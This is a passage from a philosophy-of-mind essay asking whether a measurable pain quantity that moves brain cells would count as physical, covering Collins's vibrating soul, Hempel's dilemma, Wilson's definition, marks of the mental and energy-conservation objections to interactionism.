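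Mills's next example is numbers. Hartry Field tried to show in 1980 that science could do without them, but people who think it can't do not conclude that the number seven is a physical object. This refutes the premise that whatever ideal physics invokes is physical. The objector can easily repair it by saying that whatever ideal physics invokes *as a cause* is physical. When a seven-kilogram ball dents the floor, the ball's mass helps cause the dent but the number seven does not, so the revised premise no longer covers numbers, though it still covers pain. The example does show that people can sensibly use "non-physical" for things that have nothing to do with minds.

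God is a better example, because God is supposed to act on matter. Believers say that a non-physical being has moved matter, and unbelievers understand the claim but think it is false. If "physical" meant anything able to move physical things, believers would be contradicting themselves, like someone who speaks of a married bachelor, and atheists could refute this claim just by citing the definition. The inclusion step therefore fails as an account of what the word means now.

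The example of God is less helpful for judging whether people would call *m* physical. We usually imagine God as acting by choice, whereas *m* follows an equation with coefficients. Suppose that pendulums swung aside whenever people prayed nearby, in proportion to the number praying and less at greater distances. Physicists would write down the equation, and physics textbooks might eventually include a prayer field. Perhaps we hesitate to call God physical because God is a mind, or because God obeys no equation. The example doesn't show which, so it leaves open what people would say of *m*, which is mental but does obey an equation.

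The history of physics has no example of a quantity that physicists accepted along with the way it feels, so it is a weak guide to what we would say if they accepted one. People stopped worrying about what gravity was once they had got used to its law, which seems to favour the objector, but nobody ever supposed that gravity, magnetic fields or curved space felt like anything. Heat is a closer precedent, because people first knew it by feeling it. Physicists identified heat with the motion of molecules and left the feeling of warmth to the psychologists.

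Koksvik describes how wind must once have seemed a mysterious unseen force that moved leaves and branches, until people learned that it is air in motion. Its being made of air seems a much better reason for calling it physical than its moving branches, which people could see all along. But composition can't be the only kind of reason, since an electron is physical and, as far as anyone knows, isn't made of anything else.

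### No science below physics

An objector can reply that mercury is a bad comparison. Biology draws on chemistry and chemistry draws on physics, but never the other way round. Physics has no more basic science to draw on, so whatever physical explanations require must already be part of physics.

Mills asks what "basic" would have to mean for this reply to work. It would have to mean that physical facts settle all the others, so that we cannot conceive of two worlds that match in every particle and field but differ in their biology or economics. This is plausible for biology, since what every particle in a rabbit is doing settles whether the rabbit is breathing. If physical facts settled everything in this way, explanations in physics would never need anything from outside physics.

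Mills answers that minds are the exception. Even people who can make no sense of a mind without a body usually accept that a physical duplicate of our world could conceivably contain no minds. (An interactionist has to add that something else, perhaps chance, would move the brain cells in that world the way pain moves them here.) Some people don't accept this, but Mills knew of no argument that physically identical worlds must also be mentally identical. So if physics is basic to the mind, it is basic only as a matter of fact. Interactionists deny that it is a fact, and nobody can settle that dispute by examining the word "physical".

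This argument works well against an objector who is thinking of the known particles and fields, but less well against one who already counts *m* as a physical quantity. For the second objector, a physical duplicate of our world also contains *m*, with the same couplings. To find a mental difference between the two worlds, the dualist has to say that *m* could be present and have all its effects on the brain without anybody feeling anything. Some dualists would say so. Others would say that *m* is the felt intensity of the pain, so a world without the feeling would not contain *m*. On that view, a physics that includes *m* does settle how much the pain hurts, but it does so because felt intensity is now one of the basic quantities, which is what the dualist wanted.

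According to Mills, people find the inclusion step tempting because they assume that a respectable word needs either a definition or a science to settle its use. Since nobody has a satisfactory definition of "physical", they rely on physics. But people use "game" and "chair" without either. Even if we believe in neutrinos only because of physics, it doesn't follow that we call them physical because of their place in physics. Mills allows that a place in physics might make a thing physical if the thing also met some further condition, and reports that Crane conceded as much in 1993.

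However, Mills does not know whether there is such a condition, and the comparison with games helps only in familiar cases. Somebody who uses the word "game" without difficulty may still not know whether it applies to a strange new pastime, and *m* would be much stranger than that. The criticism blocks the inference from "it acts on matter" to "it is physical", but it gives no reason to think that *m* is non-physical.

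### A soul that obeys equations

Collins (2011), in *A Scientific Case for the Soul*, describes a soul so similar to something in physics that it is a useful test of the inclusion step. The chapter appears in Baker and Goetz's *The Soul Hypothesis*, a collection of essays defending dualism. Collins starts with the number of laws that would be needed to connect brains with experiences directly. They would have to specify, for every possible arrangement of neurons, whether it is conscious and what it feels, and a list of all the cases would be far longer than a telephone book.

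Collins compares this to the position of a tribe whose members can identify every material in a radio but have never heard of electrons or radio waves. They could list which arrangements of parts work and which don't, but would probably never find a simple rule behind the list. A few laws about electrons and radio waves explain the whole list. Collins introduces the soul for the same reason. It is a single thing without parts, and it has both subjective properties, which involve consciousness, and non-subjective properties, which do not.

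The simplest model is a soul that vibrates like a guitar string. A string can vibrate as a whole, in halves, in thirds and so on, and these patterns are its harmonics. Collins supposes that the first harmonic goes with a bitter taste, the second with seeing red and the third with a pain, and that the intensity of each experience is proportional to the amplitude of its harmonic:

*I = C·A*

If the constant *C* is 5.12 for bitterness and the amplitude is 2.1, the bitterness has an intensity of 10.752 in the unit that goes with *C*. Any vibration of the string breaks down into harmonics in exactly one way, so the vibration determines everything the soul feels at that moment. The brain supplies the energy through resonance, as one tuning fork can set off another of the same pitch. Collins offers this as an illustration, then gives a version based on the strings of string theory.

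Whether such a soul is physical depends on which of its properties one considers. Collins proposes three conditions for a physical entity: we can specify its states without mentioning consciousness, a mathematical function describes those states, and equations govern how they change and how they interact with matter. Collins stipulates that the vibrations meet all three. The soul differs from an electron mainly because it also feels things, and Collins says that someone who ignored its subjective properties would in effect be proposing a new physical entity.

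Collins calls the entity in his theory an immaterial soul, but other philosophers describe it differently. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, cite Collins for the kind of dualism in which the mind is partly physical. Robinson, reviewing *The Soul Hypothesis*, takes this soul to have a physical aspect and an immaterial one, and objects that Collins never explains what binds them into one entity. That objection concerns the theory itself, but the remaining disagreement is about names, since everyone is describing the same vibrations and equations.

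A materialist could accept most of the theory, including the new vibrations, but attribute the vibrations to the brain. Collins objects that this materialist would need an extra law to specify exactly which collection of atoms has the experience, for instance whether it includes a deformed neuron at the edge of the skull. Robinson is not persuaded that such precision is necessary, because neurologists already use terms like "thalamus" in their explanations without drawing an exact boundary. Either way, the dualist and the materialist disagree about whether the thing that feels has parts, and they could express that disagreement without using the word "physical".

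The theory also separates two questions that are easy to run together, whether the soul acts on the brain and whether the *feeling* does. The vibrations could act on the brain while the feelings merely accompanied them. Someone who held this would be an interactionist about souls and an epiphenomenalist about pain. To give the feelings something to do, Collins suggests a further law, by which an experience increases the amplitude of some vibration in proportion to how intense it is and how long it lasts. Let *A₁* be the amplitude of the pain harmonic, and *A₂* the amplitude of another vibration, which the pain affects and which acts on the motor cells:

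*I = C·A₁*

*dA₂/dt = (other influences) + c·I*

Replacing *I* in the second equation with *C·A₁* gives

*dA₂/dt = (other influences) + c·C·A₁*

If *C* is 5 and *c* is 0.02, the last term is 0.1 times *A₁*. Anyone who studied the string would find one vibration driving another with a strength of 0.1, and could describe this without mentioning pain. Eliminating *m* in the earlier model left the brain cells depending on their own past, but that doesn't happen here because the present vibration fixes the intensity of the pain exactly. If the equations are deterministic, the present state of the brain and the string together determines what they will do next.

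The inclusion step therefore sensibly counts the vibrations as physical. They meet every condition that an electron meets, and belonging to a soul is not a good enough reason to exclude them. But the step doesn't settle the status of the feeling. Collins can say that one vibration drives the other by way of the pain, and a physicalist can say that it does so directly, while both accept the figure of 0.1.

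### Doing without the word

Carroll and the interactionists disagree about more than the word "physical", because they would still disagree if they stopped using it. Carroll thinks the known laws account for everything that happens in a brain, and interactionists think they do not. Both claims can be stated without the word, and recordings from brains could count for or against them. Cucu and Pitts, who defend dualism against the objection from energy conservation, conclude that a decent objection to dualism would have to come from studying the brain.

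Believers in a separate soul often care whether it can outlast the body, and they could still argue about that because the inclusion step has no bearing on it. Collins suggests that whatever makes the soul's vibrations die away might disappear at death, as a metal's electrical resistance does when it becomes a superconductor. If so, people would survive death whether or not anyone called the soul physical.

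It is harder to say what divides a dualist from an objector who accepts that the brain's laws contain *m* and insists only that *m* is physical. The dualist should ask what *m* is made of. If the objector answers that *m* consists of the activity of known particles obeying known laws, as wind consists of moving air, then *m* adds nothing to those laws, and the two disagree about how the brain works.

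The objector may instead say that *m* is basic, as electric charge seems to be. The dualist should then ask whether the felt intensity itself is basic. If the objector says yes, the two agree about everything that a property dualist cares about, and they differ only over whether to call *m* "physical". Few physicalists would be happy with this, because most hope to explain feelings in terms of things that do not feel. If the objector says no, and holds that *m* is an unfelt quantity that helps to produce the feeling as charge helps to produce lightning, then they still have the old disagreement about whether anything unfelt could add up to a pain.

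The inclusion step can't help with that disagreement, although it can seem to. Someone may get a dualist to agree that *m* is physical because it moves brain cells, and then treat it as one more quantity like charge, with nothing felt about it. An interactionist loses nothing by agreeing that *m* is physical if the word only means "acts on matter". But treating *m* like charge assumes that "physical" also means "has no felt side of its own", which nobody has argued for.

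## Definitions that might separate mental from physical quantities

Step 4 of the argument calls for a definition from the dualist that separates the intensity of a pain from an electric charge. A useful definition must meet three conditions. It must not be circular, as it would be if "mental" meant "non-physical" and "physical" meant "non-mental". It must be able to apply to a variable whose effects on the brain someone has measured, so "mental" cannot mean "without physical effects" or "beyond the reach of instruments". It must also classify the clear cases correctly, with charge, spin and entropy as physical and pain as mental. Entropy is a useful test because no single particle has it. It measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of a body's parts would look the same from outside, so a definition that works for charge can still fail for entropy.

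### Hempel's dilemma

Defining "physical" by reference to physics leads back to Hempel's dilemma, the choice between today's physics and an ideal one. Carl Hempel raised it in 1980 against the claim that all the sciences could share the language of physics. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (Gyenis, 2025) sets out the version that later philosophers, including Crane and Mellor, used against the claim that everything is physical. If "physical" refers to current physics, that claim is very probably false, because current physics is incomplete. If it refers to a future physics that nobody knows, the claim has no definite content. If it refers to an ideal physics, defined as one that accounts for everything, the claim is trivially true.

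The dilemma of whether to define "physical" by current or later physics is usually a problem for physicalists, but it also affects a dualist who wants to call *m* non-physical. By the standard of current physics, *m* is non-physical, but so is any new force between atoms, and so was the neutrino until Pauli proposed it. By the standard of future physics, the status of *m* depends on what that physics includes. By the standard of an ideal physics that accounts for everything, *m* is physical if it exists at all. None of these answers depends on whether *m* is painful. *The Eastern Magician's Apprentice in Philosophising about the Mind* (Takashima, 2025) illustrates the confusion with ghosts that make the trees in a graveyard sway on a windless night. Anyone who proved that this happens could claim either that physicalism is false or that ghosts are physical.

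Andrew Melnyk (1997) defended defining "physical" by current physics, arguing that physicalists need only think their view more likely than the rivals people have actually proposed, which it could be even if it is probably false. Jessica Wilson replies in *On Characterizing the Physical* (2005) that this cannot be anyone's attitude to current physics. The standard model and general relativity contradict each other, so they cannot both be true, and a theory with no chance of being true is not more likely than its rivals. Even if Melnyk has an answer, a dualist who called *m* nonphysical in this sense would be saying only that *m* is new to physics.

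Butterfield (1998), in *Quantum Curiosities of Psychophysics*, looks for what physical properties have in common, so that new ones can qualify. On his account, a physical property has a numerical value that someone can measure. Any change in the value follows a law that relates it to other such properties. The property is also numerically related to those physicists already know, which number between a dozen and a hundred, depending on how one counts. Butterfield admits that this definition is vague, but charge, spin and entropy correctly qualify as physical under it. *m* also seems to qualify, since it has a value, obeys a law and is related by an equation to the activity of brain cells.

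This supports the inclusion step better than Dennett's rule does, because it gives *m* several things in common with charge. But Butterfield also says that no natural science seems to have a place for the way experiences feel, and that physicalists have to show that this difference is an illusion. Calling *m* physical because it obeys an equation does not show that the difference is an illusion.

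Janice Dowell, whose proposal Wilson discusses, defines physics as the complete and ideal scientific theory of the world's most basic elements. Its laws must fit together and yield predictions, which rules out miracles. Rudolf Carnap had earlier used a similar standard against the embryologist Hans Driesch, who held that each organism has an "entelechy" that directs its growth. Carnap objected that this explained nothing. Driesch replied that physicists had introduced magnetism in the same way, and Carnap answered that they had also given laws for magnetism, from which anyone could derive predictions.

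Carnap's standard puts *m* in the same class as magnetism, because *m* comes with a law. Dowell accepts that basic mental properties could turn out to be physical, and thinks people resist this only because they find it incredible that physicists will ever conclude that quarks are conscious. Dowell's position is consistent, but it does not separate mental from non-mental quantities. Gyenis's own proposal doesn't separate them either. It drops the word "physical" and replaces it with the question of whether physics can distinguish every pair of situations that psychology can.

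### Defining the physical as the non-mental

In 1999 David Spurrett and David Papineau suggested that physicalists should take "physical" to mean "non-mental", a definition philosophers call the via negativa, or negative way. Montero and Papineau's *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism* (2005) adds that "non-mental" has to mean "not mental at the basic level". Otherwise a physicalist who thought pains were brain processes would have to call those processes both mental and non-mental.

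Under the via negativa, causal closure becomes the claim that earlier non-mental conditions determine every non-mental event, in so far as anything determines it. This claim would be false if someone found that a basic *m* drives the motor cells. Evidence can therefore count against closure, which was no longer possible once the objector treated the inclusion step as true by definition.

Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer objected that Hempel's dilemma applies again to the evidence, which comes from physiology. Current physiology does not explain every bodily movement, and future physiology might include the mental. Montero and Papineau reply that nobody has yet found a basically mental cause, and that this is enough to infer that there probably are none, even if physiologists have not found every cause. They admit that such inferences can be weak, since someone who has visited a cellar only in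 the daytime has poor evidence that no bats live there. *The Via Negativa* (2010) objects that the inference begs the question in favour of physicalism. That dispute matters for whether *m* exists, but the definition could be good even if the evidence is poor.

*The Negative Characterisation Of Physicalism* develops a different complaint, that the definition fails to exclude other things that people call non-physical. For example, an entelechy that directed the growth of a limb without thinking or feeling anything would count as physical. Physicalists should worry about this more than dualists, who only need to distinguish mental quantities such as pain from physical ones such as charge.

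### Wilson's rule

On Wilson's account, a thing is physical if current or ideal physics describes it at least approximately correctly and it is not fundamentally mental. By "fundamentally mental" Wilson means that the thing, taken by itself, either has mentality or gives mentality to something else. Charge, spin and entropy all count as physical. Pain does so only if it consists of things that are not mental. Physicalists and dualists disagree about whether it does, so a fair definition should leave that question open.

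Suppose that *m* is the felt intensity of a pain, that it is basic, and that no complete physics could leave it out. Under Wilson's rule, *m* is still non-physical, much as mercury is not biological although biologists have to mention it. The inclusion step therefore fails, and the rule supplies the further condition, besides a place in physics, that Mills could not name.

Collins compares the soul to a guitar string. If one of the soul's vibrations is enough by itself to bring about a pain, it gives mentality to something, so under this rule Wilson would presumably have to call it non-physical. This is surprising because the vibrations seemed to be physical, since they meet every condition that an electron meets.

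Barbara Montero has called the rule against basic mentality "oddly ad hoc", since it leaves scientists to settle every question about what exists except whether anything mental is basic. Physicalists would surely also object to a basic moral force, or to a basic interaction that occurs only when someone admires a painting. Wilson replies that morality and beauty presuppose minds, so the rule covers them too.

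The main argument for the rule is that people use the word "physical" to ask how minds could arise from matter. If matter could be mental at the basic level, the answer might be no stranger than the way the mass of a stone arises from the masses of its parts. Wilson doesn't claim that the word's meaning could never change. Chemists once thought that acids contained oxygen by definition, until they found that hydrochloric acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. But Wilson rejects Dowell's suggestion that people merely find conscious quarks incredible. Particles that traced out extremely complicated patterns would be incredible too, but nobody would think that they refuted physicalism.

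An objector could refuse the rule, just as a dualist can refuse a definition on which everything that acts on matter is physical. The objector would then be using "physical" differently from most physicalists. Montero thinks the rule is ad hoc, but also expects physicalists to "throw in the towel" if science ever posits basic mental entities. The rule is weak because it relies on the word "mental". Davies (2023), in *Let's Get 'Physical'*, notes that dictionaries usually explain that word by contrast with "body" and "matter", which would make the definition circular. Wilson's rule defeats the inclusion step only if people already understand what "mental" means.

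### Dryads and new particles

The same idea has spread outside academic philosophy as a definition of the supernatural. The historian Richard Carrier argues in a blog post that a thing is supernatural if it has a mental property or power that nothing non-mental fully explains. He rejects the common view that "supernatural" means "untestable". If someone could move objects by willpower alone, people would call the power supernatural, and scientists could measure it.

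One of Carrier's examples closely resembles *m*. In it, researchers detect a substance that leaves the body at death and carries the dead person's mind, and they measure its mass, volume and elasticity. On Carrier's definition, the substance is natural, however strange, if it thinks by means of particles that do not think, and supernatural if it has no relevant parts and simply has thoughts as one of its properties. Takashima imagines a similar case, in which a gas leaves a dying person, enters a pregnant woman's womb and makes the brain of the foetus resemble the dead person's. Takashima asks what could refute physicalism if this would not. On Carrier's definition, whether the gas would refute physicalism depends on how it carries the mind.

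The definition applies easily to a measured variable. To find out whether *m* is basic, researchers would look for smaller parts or processes whose combined behaviour accounted for it. If they found none, such parts or processes might still exist, but physicists have the same uncertainty about the electron. Carrier concedes that we may not always be able to tell a natural thing from a supernatural one, but insists that they would still be different.

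Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, adopts Carrier's definition in *Excluding the Supernatural*, on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines a dryad, a tree spirit who speaks English. If a microscope showed that she consisted of quarks and electrons, she would count as natural under this definition. He then argues that the idea of a basic mental thing is confused. If brains consist of quarks, something built of simple parts can make any prediction a brain can make. No observation could therefore favour a basic mind over a composite one that behaved in the same way.

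This argument proves less than Yudkowsky wants. A computer with billions of parts can predict the path of an electron, but that doesn't mean the electron has parts. If a basic and a composite *m* would behave identically, measuring behaviour would not distinguish them, but one description could still be true and the other false.

Readers who commented on *Excluding the Supernatural* raised similar doubts. One pointed out that physicists make predictions about quarks, which may well be irreducible. Another described a form of dualism that seemed testable, in which the laws of physics hold everywhere except at a few places deep in the brain, where complicated laws of psychology apply instead. Several asked why a basic mental thing would differ from a new particle, since a tree spirit not made of known particles could be added to the list and its behavior described. One commenter imagined a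 dryad made of uniform white stuff. After a trillion years of experiments, nobody has learned anything more about what she is made of, but people can still predict what she will do next.

Yudkowsky's best answer is that reductionism is ultimately disbelief in "fundamentally complicated things". To talk about her tree, the dryad needs memories, wishes and a grasp of English grammar, and it is hard to see how something without parts could have these. This is a good reason to doubt that a soul without parts could think. But *m* has only a single value at each moment and two couplings, so it is no more complicated than a particle.

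This simplicity also makes the commenters' question harder to answer for *m*. People would call the dryad mental because of what she says and does. The way *m* pushes on motor cells gives them no such reason, so something else has to distinguish *m* from a new particle.

### Five marks of the mental

Philosophers have proposed several features as marks of the mental. *The Five Marks of the Mental* (Pernu 2017) lists intentionality, consciousness, free will, purpose and normativity, and compares them to the marks of living things, such as growth and metabolism, which help us recognise life without strictly defining it. Free will and normativity are of little use here, because a variable that obeys a fixed law is a poor candidate for free will, and a pain of intensity 2 cannot be correct or mistaken as a belief can. Some philosophers have also defended lack of location and private access as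 marks of the mental. The *number* 2 could not have any of these features except lack of location, just as it could not weigh anything, so the question is whether the quantity it measures could have them.

Descartes took **lack of spatial location** as the mark of the mental. Ned Markosian, whose view Davies discusses, defines a physical object as one that has a spatial location, and Strawson, in *Real Naturalism*, counts everything that exists in space-time as physical. The toy equations give *m* a value at each moment but not at each place, so they leave open whether it has a location. Experimenters could check whether *m* affects some cells more strongly or quickly than others, and whether the difference depends on distance. If it did, *m* would be spread through space like a field.

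Even if distance made no difference, *m* would still act on one person's motor cells and not on a neighbour's, which gives it at least a rough location. Some physical quantities also have only a rough location. The entropy of a gas, for example, belongs to the gas as a whole and not to any molecule in it. Davies adds that some physicists suspect space emerges from something more basic, which they would surely still call physical. Some dualists don't want to define the mental as non-spatial anyway. Lowe, in *Substance Dualism*, argues that persons are distinct from their bodies but have a shape and size because their bodies do.

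**Aboutness.** A belief that it will rain is about rain, and a child can fear a monster that does not exist. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, Franz Brentano thought that all mental phenomena have it and nothing else does. Pain is a difficult case because a headache does not seem to be about anything, although some philosophers say it represents damage or disturbance in the head.

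C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer argued in 1986 that the usual tests for intentionality also fit physical dispositions, which are tendencies to do something in the right conditions. A brittle glass tends to break even if it never does, much as the child's fear is directed at a monster that never appears. In *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, Place (1996) examines five such tests and finds that three pick out dispositions, mental or not. An electric charge tends to attract opposite charges even when none are nearby, so it would pass too.

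It would also be hard to discover that *m* was about anything. Recordings might show that it rises with the heat of the water, but so does the liquid in a thermometer. Davies makes the same point with a signpost, which is directed at an object but has no mind. And *m* affects the motor cells only through its value, so if a value of 2 were about a burnt hand in one person and a sore tooth in another, the toy law would give the same push in both. Pernu illustrates this kind of problem with the philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a closed room who answers messages in Chinese by looking up the shapes of the characters in a rulebook, so that the meaning of the messages makes no difference to what he does.

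**Private access.** According to *Why does it matter to individuate the senses*, Brentano also thought that we are always aware of our experiences when we have them. Once an observer can work out the value of *m* from recordings, the person in pain is no longer the only one who can know it. But that person can still know it without instruments, and perhaps that is enough to make *m* mental.

But people can also tell with their eyes shut whether their legs are crossed, and leg position is physical. Experimenters could test whether people follow changes in their own *m* more accurately than an observer with good recordings does. Physicalists would expect them to, because the brain has far more connections to its own activity than any set of electrodes has. A dualist may answer that awareness of pain is more than an accurate report because the pain is felt, but then feeling, rather than privacy,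 is what distinguishes mental quantities from physical ones.

**Purpose.** Yudkowsky contrasts the idea that water runs downhill because it wants to be lower with equations that describe only how it moves. The toy law for the hand is like those equations. Pain pushes the motor cells in proportion to its intensity, and this usually gets the hand out of the water, but that result is not part of the law. An experimenter could arrange the basin so that the usual movement took the hand into hotter water. If *m* then changed its influence on the motor cells so that a different movement ended the pain, *m* would look purposeful.

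Even if a quantity adjusted its effects to reach a goal, its purpose might not be basic. A guided missile also changes course when its target moves, and it consists entirely of parts without purposes. Purpose also fits pain poorly as a mark of the mental, since a toothache, unlike a desire, need not have an aim.

**Phenomenal quality.** Pain has a felt quality, but as far as anyone knows, charge, spin and entropy do not. Some panpsychists would disagree about charge, but they regard their view as a surprising discovery about it. A quantity in an equation can count as mental by this definition if it measures how strong a feeling is, as Collins's figure of 10.752 measures a bitter taste. A feeling is still felt when its effects are measured, so *m* can qualify. The definition leaves out some mental states, such as the beliefs of someone who is fast asleep, but it covers the case that matters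 here.

Evidence that *m* has phenomenal quality would have to come from the person in pain, although proponents of integrated information theory claim that a quantity calculated from a system's physical organisation, called integrated information, measures how conscious the system is. Davies objects that people can understand the phrase "what it feels like" only if they already know what feeling is. This is true, so phenomenal quality cannot define "mental" for someone who lacks that knowledge. But the phrase does not mention the physical, so using it avoids the circularity of defining "mental" as "not physical" and "physical" as "not mental".

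### Pointing instead of defining

A dualist can reply that nobody needs a definition of "mental", any more than of "game" or "chair". Most attempts to define even ordinary words fail. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay showed this with "dog". Defining a dog as a four-footed animal that people keep as a pet would include cats, and adding that dogs bark would still include a cat that learned to bark. Yet nobody doubts that dogs exist. Lowe likewise relies on examples to identify the mental, since nobody has produced a definition that satisfies everyone. Lowe's examples, which nearly everyone accepts, are pain and desire as mental properties and mass and velocity as physical ones.

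Defining by pointing works well for pain itself. Anyone who wants to know what "mental" means in this argument can put a hand in hot water and attend to what happens. Davies warns that pointing always depends on some prior understanding, because someone told to attend to "that" might think of the heat, the hand or the water. But people learn the word "pain" without much trouble, and physicalists use it as confidently as dualists do.

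A variable found with instruments is harder to point to. The researchers have a curve on a screen, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether it shows a feeling. Even if the curve matches the person's ratings perfectly, the variable might be the pain, cause the pain, or share a cause with it. If *m* is an unfelt cause of the pain, pointing to the pain does not show that *m* is mental, because a cause need not share the properties of its effect.

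Pointing to pain also can't show that it is basic, which Wilson and Carrier both require. People pointed to water for thousands of years without learning that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Some philosophers answer that we know pain's nature directly by having it, whereas we know water only through its effects on us. Davies quotes Galen Strawson making a similar claim about experience in general. If this is right, then a pain made of unfelt parts should perhaps strike us as impossible. But a person can be fully aware of how a pain feels without knowing everything about it, and physicalists think that its composition is one of the things the person can fail to know.

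Finally, pointing can define a quantity only where someone is able to point. Suppose that researchers find the same unexplained influence, with the same coefficients, in a patient under anaesthetic and in a dish of living neurons. The dualist may want to say that it is the same quantity and so must also be felt. Scientists do reason this way. Butterfield mentions helium, which astronomers discovered in the Sun in 1868, 27 years before anyone found it on Earth. Chemists could eventually check that a sample of the gas gave off the same light, but nobody could check the dish in a similar way, because it cannot rate its pain or watch a screen. Since the equations are the same either way, the dualist would have to decide whether *m* is mental wherever it occurs or only where someone feels it.

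## What conservation laws and known physics allow

Interactionists hold that *m*, whatever it should be called, moves brain cells, and that the known physical quantities do not account for everything those cells do. Many philosophers think physics has already ruled this out, because moving anything takes energy.

### The energy objection

Leibniz raised the first version of the objection that a mind acting on the body would violate conservation laws in the 1690s. Descartes had thought that nature conserves the size of each body times its speed. Speed has no direction, so a soul could change the direction of moving matter without changing the total. Leibniz pointed out that the conserved quantity is momentum, which has a direction, so a soul that deflected matter would change the total. He concluded that soul and body never act on each other and only stay coordinated, a view he called pre-established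 harmony. Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, traces the objection to the present. Dennett wrote in 1991 that many regard it as "the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism", and Mario Bunge warned in 1980 that if minds moved matter, physics, chemistry, biology and even economics would collapse.

The conservation argument against interactionist dualism is that no non-physical mind moves matter in the brain, because energy would not be conserved there if one did, and energy is always conserved.

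Conservation of energy means that the energy in a region changes only by the amount that flows across the region's boundary. The brain's energy can therefore change without violating conservation, since blood constantly brings in fuel and carries off heat. Physicists apply this rule to every region, however small, which makes it stricter than the rule most people learn at school, that the total energy of the universe never changes. Cucu and Pitts add that cosmologists doubt whether that total has a definite value.

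Some dualists have tried to satisfy the school version of energy conservation. C. D. Broad suggested that the mind only redistributes energy. C. J. Ducasse suggested that whenever energy appears in one place, an equal amount vanishes from another. The local rule forbids Ducasse's exchange, because energy would leave one region and appear in another without crossing the space between them.

### Where conservation comes from

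In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that if the laws of physics are the same at all times, energy is conserved. Lifting a one-kilogram weight by one metre takes about 9.8 joules. If gravity were a tenth weaker on Mondays, it would take only 8.8 joules on a Monday, and someone who lifted the weight then and lowered it on Tuesday would gain a joule from nowhere every week. Similarly, momentum is conserved if the laws are the same in all places. The theorem applies to theories whose equations follow from the principle of least action, which include nearly all of fundamental physics. This principle picks out what actually happens by comparing the value of one quantity, the action, across all the things that might have happened.

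Noether also proved the converse, that if energy is conserved, the laws are the same at all times. So if something makes the laws differ from one time to another, energy is not conserved. Cucu and Pitts apply this to minds. If Susie's soul starts the movement of her arm by acting on nerves in her brain, it does so only there and only during her lifetime. Because its influence is limited to certain times and places, neither energy nor momentum is conserved in her brain when it acts. Both are still conserved everywhere else.

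Cucu and Pitts therefore accept that interaction breaks conservation, but they argue that pointing this out restates interactionism without refuting it. In their view, anyone who insists that energy is conserved in the brain is assuming that no mind acts there, which is the point in dispute.

Cucu and Pitts are right that the two claims are too close for one to serve as independent evidence against the other. But the objector can say that energy has been conserved wherever anyone has checked, and that the brain is just one more place. Cucu and Pitts answer that nearly all the checks were made where no interactionist expected a mind to act. They admit that making an exception for brains without any grounds would be as unreasonable as making one for Venus, but they think the arguments for dualism are such grounds. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how good those arguments are,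 and someone who finds them poor has every reason to expect energy to be conserved in the brain too.

Cucu and Pitts also point out that scientists routinely study systems driven from outside. A child on a swing, for example, gains energy when a parent pushes. This comparison helps the dualist less than it seems to, because the parent loses the energy that the swing gains and the total stays the same, while nothing loses the energy that Susie's brain gains.

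An interactionist might count the mind as part of the system when asking whether energy is conserved. In the toy laws for the hand in hot water, the coupling *g* is constant over time, and only the value of *m* changes. If the system is only the brain, *m* is a changing outside influence, and the brain's energy is not conserved. The total energy of the brain and *m* together might still be conserved, provided that *m* has energy.

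### A mind with energy of its own

In a proposal of this kind, the philosopher W. D. Hart imagines a disembodied person who can see. Light passes straight through the place from which the person sees but loses a little energy there, and the person gains visual experience in fixed proportion to the energy lost.

The earlier model of a group of brain cells and a pain happens to work this way. The cells' activity *p* ran 1, 1.1, 1.17, 1.219, while the pain *m* ran 2, 1.8, 1.66, 1.562. Whenever *p* rises, *m* falls by twice as much, so *2p + m* is always 4. If *p* measured the energy of the cells, they would gain one unit of energy for every two units of pain lost.

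This depends on the numbers, however. If the pain keeps 0.7 of its value at each step instead of 0.8, then *p* gains 0.1 while *m* loses 0.4 in the first step, and *p* gains 0.05 while *m* loses 0.26 in the second, so no single exchange rate fits both steps. Cucu and Pitts illustrate the general point, that having exchange rates does not guarantee that a total is conserved, with an airport currency desk that buys dollars at one rate and sells them at another.

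Cucu and Pitts also doubt that mental energy makes sense. A one-gram weight moving at two metres a second has 0.002 joules of energy, and they ask what change in a belief or desire could offset that. Hart had anticipated such questions, saying that physicists do not explain how mass turns into energy in an atom bomb either. Cucu and Pitts reply that physicists do explain it, with exact quantities on both sides. To give the mind energy in the same sense, a dualist would have to describe the mind with the kind of equations that Noether's theorem covers. A person's thoughts would then follow from causes that seem to have little to do with reasons.

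That is a serious problem for a theory of deliberation, but less so for a theory of pain. Pain has an intensity, and it would not be very surprising if that intensity obeyed an equation. Researchers could also look for a fixed rate of exchange in recordings. But a quantity that took energy from the brain and returned it at a fixed rate would look more like a stretched spring or a charged battery than *m* did before.

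### A mind that alters the constants

In 1992 Lowe suggested another way the mind might act on the brain without creating energy. It might slightly change a physical constant, such as the charge of the electron or the strength of gravity, only at the place where it acts.

A stretched spring illustrates the problem. One with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, stretched by a tenth of a metre, stores one joule. If its stiffness rises to 220 while it stays stretched, it stores 1.1 joules, although nobody has pulled it further.

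Cucu and Pitts carry out the same calculation for a field, which is a quantity with a value at every point of space and time. Their field *φ* lies along a line and stands in for all the usual fields of physics, and *k(t,x)* stands in for the constant that the mind can vary. (It has nothing to do with the earlier *k*, the rate at which pain fades.) Let *v* be the rate at which *φ* changes over time and *u* the rate at which it changes along the line. The field obeys the law

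*∂v/∂t = ∂u/∂x − k·φ*

and the energy at each point is

*½·v² + ½·u² + ½·k·φ²*

Energy flows along the line at the rate *−u·v*. To see whether it is conserved, add the rate at which the energy at a point grows to the rate at which energy flows away from that point. If nothing creates or destroys energy, the two cancel. Here they add up to

*v·(∂v/∂t − ∂u/∂x + k·φ) + ½·φ²·∂k/∂t*

The field equation makes the bracket zero, leaving *½·φ²·∂k/∂t*, half the square of the field times the rate at which the "constant" changes. The spring gives the same result, since its stiffness rises by 20 and ½ × 0.1² × 20 is the extra 0.1 joule.

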